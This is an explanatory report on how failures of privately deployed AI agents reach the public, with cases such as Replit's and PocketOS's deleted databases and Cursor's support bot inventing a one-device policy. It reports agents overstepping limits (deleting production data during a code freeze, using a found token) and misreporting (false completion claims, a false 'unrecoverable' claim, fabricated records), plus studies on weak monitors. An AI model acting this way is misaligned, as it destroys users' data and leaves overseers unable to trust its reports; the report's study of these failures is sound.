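# How failures of privately deployed AI agents became public

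## What has to happen before a private failure becomes public

Whether the public hears about an AI agent's failure can depend on whether the owner discloses it. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the owner may post about it that evening with screenshots, and newspapers may carry the story within days. But the public won't hear about the same failure if the owner restores last night's backup, loses an afternoon and tells nobody.

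Businesses now run AI agents in large numbers, mostly where outsiders cannot observe them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 85% reported agents in production, meaning live business use. The public learns of these agents' failures almost entirely from people who chose to disclose them or had to.

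### Agents, bots and the parties around them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions with tools, such as running commands or changing files, rather than only answer in text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model reads the result before planning the next one. A mistake in the plan can therefore change real data before anyone has read the plan.

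Some definitions are stricter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 prominent products, counts a system as an agent only if, among other things, it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and handle loosely specified tasks. That would exclude many customer service bots.

A support bot is an automated system that answers a company's customers. Some can act on accounts, but even one that only writes replies can do harm if a customer spends money because of a reply.

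The vendor is the company that makes or sells an AI product, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "provider" for roughly what this report calls a vendor, and its "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. When one company is both vendor and deployer, it holds the records and also has the most to lose from disclosing them.

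A system is privately deployed when it runs inside an organisation, or in one-to-one exchanges with the organisation's customers, where outsiders do not see what it does.

### How private is private?

Privacy here is a matter of degree. It depends on how many people can see a failure and how free they are to talk.

A developer who uses a coding tool on a personal account can see nearly everything about a failure, including the instructions, the agent's replies, usually the commands it ran, and the damage. The developer is often both the deployer and the victim, with no employer to ask before posting about it. The vendor may also have a copy of the session. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions that developers had left in public code repositories or agreed to share, though they could count only the breakdowns that a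 developer objected to in the chat.

A support bot talks to customers one at a time, so a customer cannot tell whether a thousand other people got the same answer. The deployer can usually read all the conversations, but someone there has to look. The customer may not even know that a machine wrote the reply. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of their 30 agents. Platforms for building agents generally leave the duty to disclose to the businesses that use them. Neither the platform nor the business sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every use, while the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

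Agents that only employees use are the hardest to observe from outside. If a failure affects customers at all, they see an outage or a wrong bill, with no sign that an agent was involved. Employees can see more, but they usually owe their employer confidentiality. Sometimes even the employer doesn't know about an agent. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. Staufer and colleagues left company-internal products out of their index because it covered only products that the public can use.

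### Four steps from failure to publicity

Every publicly known case has gone through four steps: somebody noticed the failure, somebody traced it to the AI system, somebody who knew about it told outsiders, and a news outlet, a court or an incident database (a public collection of reported AI failures and harms) took it up. The order can vary. For example, a customer may complain online about a strange reply before anyone establishes that a bot wrote it. A failure can also become only partly public, as when people outside the company know about an outage but not that an AI agent was behind it.

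Many failures are harder to notice than a deleted database, and the agent's own account of its work is a poor guide to them. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models long programming jobs in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code, and graded every step with tests that the agent mostly could not see. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent declared the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Steps that agents declared complete in this way still failed 57% of the time, against 65% for all steps, so the declaration carried little information. Results varied widely by model, from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7.

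Zeng and colleagues chose hard jobs, so the failure rates they found don't show how often agents fail at ordinary office work. But in both settings, the person in charge has the agent's report and usually no hidden test to check it against.

Customers of a support bot can be in the same position. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models of the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generation. In 616 of them, the agent falsely claimed to have completed something, such as a refund or a cancellation. These false claims made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Advani cautions that it would take more such settings to show that the checking caused the difference.

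Advani tested whether a second language model could monitor an agent, using five models and several sets of instructions. At best, the monitor rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agent's confident closing message tended to mislead it, as it would a customer. Simple statistical classifiers that Advani trained on labelled examples did considerably better, so these errors can be detected, but only if someone installs the detector and reads what it flags.

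A real customer would presumably find out when the money didn't arrive. Silent errors are often discovered late, which makes them harder to trace.

Tracing a failure means connecting the damage to the AI system when there are other possible explanations, such as a careless employee, a faulty software release or a customer who misread the page. Companies' own records can be misleading, because an agent that works through an employee's login leaves that employee's name in the log. In the January 2026 survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey with the identity company Strata, 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments. Borrowed logins are a problem whatever the true figure, but the exact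 percentages deserve little weight because they are self-assessments, and Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the January survey and helped to write its questions.

Even good logs do not guarantee that the agent's role becomes public. If an engineer approved a command that the agent proposed, the company can attribute the incident to human error without stating anything false, and leave the agent out of its account.

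Vendors and deployers hold most of the evidence that could decide such questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, the details of its tools, and its chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Users and outsiders often lack much of this, and some of it is later deleted or never stored. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. If a customer discovers a missing refund after six weeks, the model's maker may no longer have the conversation, although the deployer may have kept a copy.

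Many failures stop at this stage because nobody who knows about them has a reason to tell outsiders. Employment contracts and settlements commonly forbid disclosure. Managers do not want to look foolish in front of customers, and if the backup worked, there is little to complain about. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of what they find. Reid and colleagues expect reputational concerns to keep suppressing public reports. They also say that organisations regularly discover subtle, unexpected failures internally, but that no collection exists to receive them.

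METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had a little success in getting companies to disclose incidents. Its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. Companies that took part in METR's early 2026 risk assessment supplied two of them, both anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

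News of failures still spreads privately. In *Poll*, a blog post that asked readers whether they had observed AI agents doing harm, Herb Sutter wrote that he had been regularly hearing reports about agent products across companies and industries. These reports are hearsay, and nobody can count them, but they suggest that a fair number of professionals know of some failures that are absent from any public record.

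Telling outsiders about a failure may not make it widely known if nobody repeats the story. Reporters want proof, and a user with two screenshots has less of it than a company with complete logs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed agent events, also requires evidence. It includes a case only if there is a retrievable source with a quotable passage that establishes what happened, and it left out 52 other leads that lacked such a source.

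Even a well-documented failure is unlikely to become public if journalists don't find it interesting. A wiped database makes the news, but a bot that misquotes a delivery fee does not, even if it does so every day. Editors' choices also affect which failures enter incident collections, because two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, find their cases in news articles.

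### The routes out

A route to publicity is how a failure first reaches people outside the organisations and users involved. Known cases have taken several routes, each bypassing a different obstacle.

The shortest route is a public post by the user, because the same person notices the failure, traces it and reports it. In July 2025, for example, a user posted that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database. This route works best when the user owns the data and has no employer to answer to.

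Customers of a support bot usually see only their own conversations, but they can compare answers, typically on a forum. When several strangers report the same odd reply, that suggests a fault in the system rather than a misunderstanding, and their matching accounts provide some of the proof that a single complaint lacks.

A legal claim, unlike a complaint, goes before a body that weighs the evidence and may publish its decision. The customer must have lost enough to bother with a claim and must have kept a record of the exchange. The company can usually keep the matter quiet by paying the customer early.

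When only employees use an agent, its failures often become public because employees talk to reporters or give them documents. The sources tend to be anonymous, and the company knows more than the newspaper does, so people frequently argue afterwards about whether the failure was caused by the agent or by the person who was supposed to supervise it.

Finally, a company may disclose a failure itself, a victim outside the company may find it, or an authority may require an account. Legal duties to report are limited. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most wrong answers from a support bot would not meet that definition. Reporting a failure to an authority also does not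 by itself make it public.

Which failures become well known depends on these routes as well as on how the agents behave. Reid and colleagues give two recent failures as examples of what reaches the public, the Replit deletion and an agent that emptied a Meta employee's inbox, and cite the user's own post on X for both. The 24 cases in METR's catalogue that come from public documents were all published by AI companies. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it issues with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR could collect only cases that somebody had written up in enough detail, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Likewise, coding agents may be in the news for deleting data because they are unusually destructive or because developers are unusually ready to post about it.

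## When the user posts about it: Replit, PocketOS and other deleted data

Jason Lemkin had been posting about his coding agent for a week before he reported that it had deleted his database. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service on which people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want, which is known as vibe coding. His posts on X began on 11 July, according to Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, and a blog post followed on 12 July.

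### Replit's deleted database

Lemkin's early posts were happy. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). But in Gil's chronology, the agent had already begun inventing people and reports and overwriting real entries with fake ones by the fourth day.

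On Friday 18 July, Lemkin posted on X that Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when he had told the agent to change nothing. He attached a screenshot and later posted more of the agent's messages. The live database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent could reach them because Replit then used a single database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realised.

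The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and on Saturday 19 July, before most of the press had covered the story, he posted that it had worked. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. SFist reported that Replit attributed the false statement to "hallucination".

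Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July. (Gil dates the apology to the Monday, but SFist's copy of the post shows 20 July.) He confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this unacceptable, and said his staff had worked over the weekend to start separating test databases from live ones. He pointed to a one-click restore, announced a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. That day Lemkin replied that these were "mega improvements", but he also complained that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. Fortune had covered the story by 23 July.

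Masad's confirmation is the best evidence in the case, because he had a strong reason to deny the deletion if he could. Much of the other evidence depends on what Lemkin chose to show. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubted whether a quickly made trial project should be called "production".

Some details also changed as people retold the story. SFist describes the invented data as part of an attempt to cover up the deletion, but in Gil's chronology the agent was inventing people and reports days earlier. The Register quotes Lemkin on his eleven warnings in capital letters right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people, while SaaStr's later article connects them to the code freeze. These discrepancies make the popular version, in which the agent deletes the data and then forges replacements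 to hide it, less certain, but they don't cast doubt on the deletion itself.

### PocketOS and the nine-second call

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described how he lost the firms' records on Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

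To do that it needed permission, and it found an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the whole thing took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on it too.

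Crane says that he publicly notified Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. That makes Friday's message the first public sign of the failure, although hardly anyone outside the two companies would have understood it. He posted the long account on Saturday, including the command, the agent's written explanation and an invitation for reporters to contact him. It had more than 6.8 million views by 30 April, when ABC News covered the case in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

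Meanwhile, people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports differ on what data PocketOS permanently lost. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap remained even after Railway had restored the data. That was true on Saturday, but the article came out later and seems to have repeated it by mistake. On Sunday Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Two days later Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database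 gets their data* also reported the recovery. No outsider has checked the restored database, but the customer and the host agree, though they had opposite interests on this point. The lasting damage was probably a lost weekend for PocketOS and its customers.

Abdelwahab also explains why Crane thought the backups were gone. The agent's command had also removed the ordinary backups from Railway's records, so Crane's dashboard showed none available. Railway keeps a second set of "disaster" backups at another site, but only Railway could see them.

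Railway's staff responded publicly and in detail. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after he contacted Crane, and blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Railway also gave users 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through its API, which had previously taken effect immediately. Deletions made through the dashboard could already be undone for 48 hours. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but his article includes no reply from either.

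### Smaller losses

Most posts of this kind involve one person's files. In the same month as the Replit deletion, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, published an account of how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had lost files it was supposed to move into a new folder. The command to create the folder had failed, but the agent continued as though it had succeeded. Windows treated the missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file the agent moved overwrote the previous one.

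In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to check with her before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She said the inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation to save space and lost her instruction in the process.

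In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, a file storage service that keeps old versions. He posted a screenshot on X as a public service announcement. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reported that the post had over two million views.

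Other cases have surfaced with less detail. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Crane's post lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who was looking for duplicate articles and lost a dissertation. Some of these complaints were already public on Cursor's own forum, though few people outside it were likely to see them.

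### The television season that an AI agent may never have touched

The most widely repeated story of October 2026 looked similar, but nobody had posted a chat log or named the agent. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, which was due to start on 22 November. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) makes clear that the claim came from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

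TV4, the channel that had commissioned the show, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and a delay until 2027, and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* recounts how TV4's position then changed during the day. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first denied that an AI agent had acted on its own. She added that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and no AI involvement. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The raw footage had survived, so the editors could start again.

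The claim spread anyway, even within TV4. The channel's news desk repeated it before reporting the denial, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the presenter, Ahmed Berhan, saying he knew AI would be the death of him. His remark doesn't corroborate the claim, because Aftonbladet's reporter had just suggested the AI explanation to him. Five days later, Priestley (2026) set out the denial in full in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, but Tom's Hardware still listed the season among agents' reported deletions in its later article about Baude.

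On the present evidence, the TV4 case should not count as a known AI agent failure. Anyone who says that an agent deleted a television season needs to provide evidence, and Aftonbladet's sources have so far provided nothing that outsiders can check. Lemkin and Crane had screenshots and commands, and the companies concerned confirmed the central facts. TV4's denial is not conclusive either. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that the channel reached its finding within hours and has kept the details private. Lindqvist's first statement also did not rule out that a person using an AI tool was responsible.

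### What the posters had in common

Lemkin and Crane were founders, and Baude, Yue and Gupta had lost files or emails of their own, so none of them needed a manager's permission to post. Crane's claim to the data was weaker because the bookings belonged in practice to the rental firms, but he controlled the account and could decide what to say about it.

Lemkin and Crane could also risk annoying a supplier. Lemkin wrote in a later article for SaaStr that he had over $100 million to invest through his fund. Crane was a small customer, but his business was already in trouble and he had contacted lawyers.

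An existing audience helped Lemkin but was not essential. Crane's story became public even though his company, PocketOS, was obscure. In a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, reproduced on Brian Lovin's site, one commenter could find nothing about PocketOS on Google and suspected that someone had written the post to provoke outrage. Railway's reply removed that doubt. Crane had a vivid account, a named chief executive to address and a chat log that reporters could quote.

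When a coding agent deletes a user's files, the user can usually take a screenshot of an exchange in which the agent describes the loss, whereas someone whose disk fails can show only that the files are gone.

Posting also helped the users. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and announced changes Lemkin had asked for. Crane had waited more than a day for Railway to tell him whether it could recover his data, and he got the data back the day after his long post. Leib quotes him as saying that Cooper stepped in the moment he found out, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's claim to have alerted Cooper on Friday. Either way, the post's several million readers probably made the case more urgent.

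Neither founder turned against the technology. Crane told ABC News he was still "extremely bullish" on AI, and Lemkin wrote in SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025) that by late 2025 he was at Replit giving a talk about the ten or more apps he had built with it. This makes it harder to dismiss them as critics looking for a scandal, although both ran businesses that could benefit from the attention.

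### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed without checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane treated this as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The press also likes such admissions, which give a data loss a culprit that doesn't contest the blame. Fortune put the Replit agent's apology in its headline, and Leib quoted the PocketOS confession at length.

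When a language model has to explain an earlier action, it writes new text based on the conversation so far, which by then includes the command, its result, the rules and an angry question. The model can often describe all of these correctly, but the reason it gives may not be what led to the command. It will usually give a reason whether or not it has any access to the real one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

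Some claims in the PocketOS agent's confession are better supported than others. Railway confirmed that the agent deleted the volume using a token it had found. Crane says that the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, so the agent had probably been given them. It broke them less clearly than the confession suggests. The rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands", but git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent argued after the deletion that what it had done was far worse, which is a fair reading of the rule's purpose.

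The agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging is weaker still, since nobody has confirmed it. Abdelwahab offers another explanation, that an agent often has no working sense of the difference between staging and production. The confession doesn't show which explanation is right, and they call for different remedies. Clearer documentation might help if the agent guessed wrong about Railway's system, but an agent that never considered the difference might ignore the documentation too.

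The Replit agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was false, and anyone could check it by trying a rollback. Since the agent was wrong about a fact so easy to check, its claim to have "panicked", which nobody can check, is very weak evidence of why it acted. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* repeats the agent's score of 95 out of 100 for the severity of its error, but the agent gave a score only because Lemkin asked for one. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, though the app was about a week old. At most, that could be true of the data that SaaStr had collected.

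The agent's first message to Baude named the files it had deleted, said that it had not restored them, and mentioned one wrong page reference it had found along the way. Baude could check all of that. The agent wrote that it had acted through its own "carelessness" only after he replied with an expletive. Tom's Hardware later treated the case as an accident, distinct from those in which agents delete things on their own initiative. That may be right, but the main support for it is the agent's own words.

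Gupta's explanation of the Gemini CLI case is easier to verify because it concerns commands. Anyone with a Windows computer can test it by moving a file to a folder that does not exist. For PocketOS, an investigator would want the full record that Ezell and colleagues describe, and could then rerun the situation many times, changing one rule or one file at a time, to see what made the deletion more likely. A screenshot of an apology, which is what most readers remember, cannot replace this kind of investigation.

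### Whose fault was it?

Many technical readers thought the agents were getting too much of the blame. The Stack criticized Lemkin for not reading the manual. Replit's introductory documentation said plainly that a rollback also reverses changes to the database, so he did not have to believe the agent when it told him otherwise. Lemkin partly accepts this criticism, and told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

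Crane drew harsher criticism. *Empty Pockets*, on the programming-disaster site The Daily WTF, criticises Railway's all-powerful tokens but also PocketOS for storing one in its codebase. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the loss on a decision to give an agent access to production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment.

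That last claim does not fit the accounts of the people involved. Crane says the agent was working in staging, and Abdelwahab agrees that it got into production with a token it found on the user's machine. PocketOS did leave the token where the agent could find it, but that is a different mistake from giving the agent the token, and anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know which mistake PocketOS made.

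Crane and Railway also disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit them, so every token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's account is more specific and probably right. However, Abdelwahab's list does not include an ordinary token that could only change domain names, which was all Crane wanted.

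Crane's demand for a confirmation step also drew objections. One Hacker News commenter asked where anybody would type "DELETE" in an API, which lets programs send each other commands without a person present. Railway's solution avoids this problem by carrying out the delete command but keeping the data for two days. It protects equally well against a careless agent, a careless engineer and a badly written script.

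The critics are right that better permissions and backups would have contained both failures, and Masad and Abdelwahab conceded this when their companies changed the products. Weak safeguards explain why the deletions could succeed, but not why an agent with a routine task, or one under orders to change nothing, tried to delete anything. Crane's most useful observation is that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement has to be built into the systems the model can reach. A deployer who accepts this will restrict the agent's access and will still want to know how often it ignores instructions.

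The criticism may also affect which failures people post about. Strangers debated Lemkin's and Crane's competence for days, so users who suspect that a loss was mostly their own fault have a good reason to restore what they can and say nothing. If they do stay quiet, the public cases will lean towards users who felt wronged by a vendor and under-represent failures in badly protected systems, where agents presumably do the most damage.

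### What would have kept these cases private

If the agent had correctly told Lemkin that a rollback would work, he would have had his records back on Friday. He would probably still have posted about it, as he had about nearly everything else that week, but a database that disappears for half an hour is a much smaller story than one that is gone for good. If someone at a client company had run the same trial under a confidentiality agreement, there would have been no posts, and Masad could have dealt with the matter by email.

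If the undo period in Railway's dashboard had also covered this deletion, Crane would have reversed it on Friday afternoon, before any rental firm noticed. Crane wrote on Saturday that he was appalled by Railway's response and that Cooper should have called him personally. Even without an undo period, a quick private answer from Railway might have kept the affair to Friday's brief exchange on X. In that case, the rental firms would still have known that their bookings were missing, but would have had no way to tell that an AI agent was responsible.

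A good backup does not always keep a failure private. Baude had recovered all his files, and nobody else had been harmed or had seen the failure, so he could easily have said nothing. He posted because he thought other people should know, and perhaps because it was a good story. Yue could have kept quiet just as easily, and her line of work gave her more reason to be embarrassed.

Mastiff and TV4, however, could not hide the television season's delay, because its premiere had been announced. They could still withhold the cause, and most viewers would have accepted the phrase "technical breakdown" if nobody had talked to Aftonbladet.

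## When many customers get the same wrong answer: Cursor's support bot

Lemkin and Crane knew that an AI agent had deleted their data because they were working with it at the time. In the Cursor case of April 2025, the customer did not know that AI was involved. He had emailed a support address and received a confident, false answer under the name Sam.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. This incident involved Cursor's support bot, Sam, which only wrote an email. Sam was separate from the Cursor coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data a year later.

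### From a logout to the press

A developer who goes by BrokenToasterOven on Reddit worked on a desktop, a laptop and a remote machine. On Monday 14 April, he noticed that logging in to Cursor on one machine ended his session on every other, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), Creative Collaboration's reprint of an Ars Technica report. dev.ua's *Cursor AI tech support bot fooled a user who contacted it* reports that he wrote to Cursor's support address and soon got a reply. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, quotes the reply's main point, that Cursor was meant for one device per subscription "as a core security feature".

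The developer posted about this on Reddit, where readers thought it was an official policy change. Several said they were cancelling. One said he ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. The developer cancelled too, and wrote that his workplace was "purging it completely", according to an Ars Technica passage in the blog post *Amazing things are happening with “vibe” coders* (2025). Moderators then locked the thread and removed the original post.

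Cursor replied in the thread about three hours after the story broke there. It said that it had no such policy, that customers were free to use several machines, and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Fisher and dev.ua attribute this reply to an unnamed representative. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register at length, attributes it to Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder and chief executive. None of these accounts gives clock times, so it is unclear whether the moderators removed the post before or after Cursor's reply.

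The story kept spreading after the removal because programmers were also discussing it on Hacker News and reporters could still quote the deleted text. Ars Technica's report came out by Thursday 17 April and Fortune's on Saturday 19 April. On Hacker News, Truell apologised again and said Cursor had refunded the developer and now labelled any AI responses it used in email support. eWeek later wrote that Cursor had refunded "affected users", but the statement Slashdot relays mentions only the user who raised the issue.

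*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes a "wave of cancellations", but the public evidence for one is limited. Several people said on Reddit that they had cancelled, and others threatened to. Only Cursor knows how many subscriptions it lost, and some people who threatened to leave may have stayed after reading the correction. Cursor did not respond to Goldman's request for comment.

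AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* dates the incident to 19 April, the day of Goldman's article and five days after the developer noticed the logouts. Anyone who used that date to measure how quickly failures become public would miss most of the delay.

### A login bug and a false explanation

The logouts were real, and Sam did not cause them. Cursor had changed its software to make sessions more secure. The eventual diagnosis was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, it created unwanted login sessions.

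Customers worked out much of this themselves. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a single login had produced more than ten active sessions in his account settings and logged out his other device. Others had the same problem, and one found that version 0.48.9 opened more than ten sessions per login, that version 0.48.7 opened only one, and that going back to the older version fixed everything. In another thread, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a user observed that two Cursor windows on the same computer were logging each other out, which a limit on devices could not explain.

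Sam's email was a second, independent fault, but it had more basis than press reports suggested. When customers complained about the logouts in the same forum thread, somebody replied that they shouldn't use Cursor on multiple devices simultaneously. Several readers took this for a rule and were furious. A later reply, apparently from staff, confirmed that customers could use only one machine at a time, but added that the company wanted to support people who owned several and that recent changes had caused unintended side effects. In *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account*, the answer was that two or three devices were fine but that using them simultaneously might get an account restricted.

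Similar advice appears in threads that seem to be later. One reply in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* warns that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse, and *macOs with virtualized Fedora* contains much the same warning.

Truell was right that Cursor had no rule of one device per subscription. But Cursor seems to have discouraged people from using several devices at once, without explaining this well, and Sam's answer was an exaggerated version of this. Nobody outside the company knows whether the bot had access to material like these forum replies. If it did, clearer documentation might have prevented the mistake, and a human support worker with the same muddled guidance might have written something similar. If the bot made up the rule from nothing, Cursor would need another remedy, such as checking that each answer is based on a written policy.

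It is also uncertain how many customers received the false rule. The Register refers to "some folks", and the AI Incident Database's extract from The New York Times to "several customers". freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, says the bot gave multiple users the same rule as if from a manual. But the only email these accounts quote is BrokenToasterOven's. Other customers may well have received the rule, since many people had the same problem and Cursor used AI to answer support email first. There is much better evidence that many customers were logged out.

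### What customers can check by comparing notes

Sam's answer applied to every subscriber, so any subscriber could check it against their own experience. Someone who had used Cursor on two computers for months could say so. Others could check what Cursor had promised when they paid, and one forum user complained that no such restriction had appeared when they bought it. Truell could then settle the matter in one public sentence, without looking up anyone's account or disclosing private information.

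Suppose Sam had instead told one customer that a refund had gone out on Tuesday. Other customers could not have checked this against their own refunds. The customer could only have waited and checked a bank statement, and Cursor could hardly have discussed somebody's payments on Reddit. Many of the false claims in Advani's simulated conversations were of this kind.

Real examples of failures involving a single customer are scarce. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of chatbot promises, cites a post on a Reddit legal advice forum about a British shop's bot that gave a customer an 80% discount. Normally, only the shop and that customer would have known. Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a healthcare AI company, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same canned, "likely AI-generated" response several times about an error that never cleared. She stopped using the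 product. She had no false rule to show other customers, and she could only guess that a machine had written the replies. Her complaint would probably have stayed private if a reporter hadn't been working on the Sam story.

Comparing experiences can mislead customers even when a rule is general. Reddit readers recognised the logouts from their own machines, which made Sam's explanation look confirmed, but they had confirmed only the symptom. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* notes that a made-up policy carries the same authority for the customer as a real one if it comes through the company's own support channel. The forum users learned more because they changed only the version of the program and looked at what happened.

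A bot that contradicts itself is probably easier to catch than one that repeats the same mistake. Marcus Merrell of the software-testing firm Sauce Labs, quoted in eWeek, listed "non-deterministic results" among Sam's problems, meaning that the same question can get different answers. Customers who compared notes and found different explanations would soon suspect that something was wrong with the support desk. If they had all received the same false rule, they would be more likely to believe it was company policy.

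### A bot called Sam

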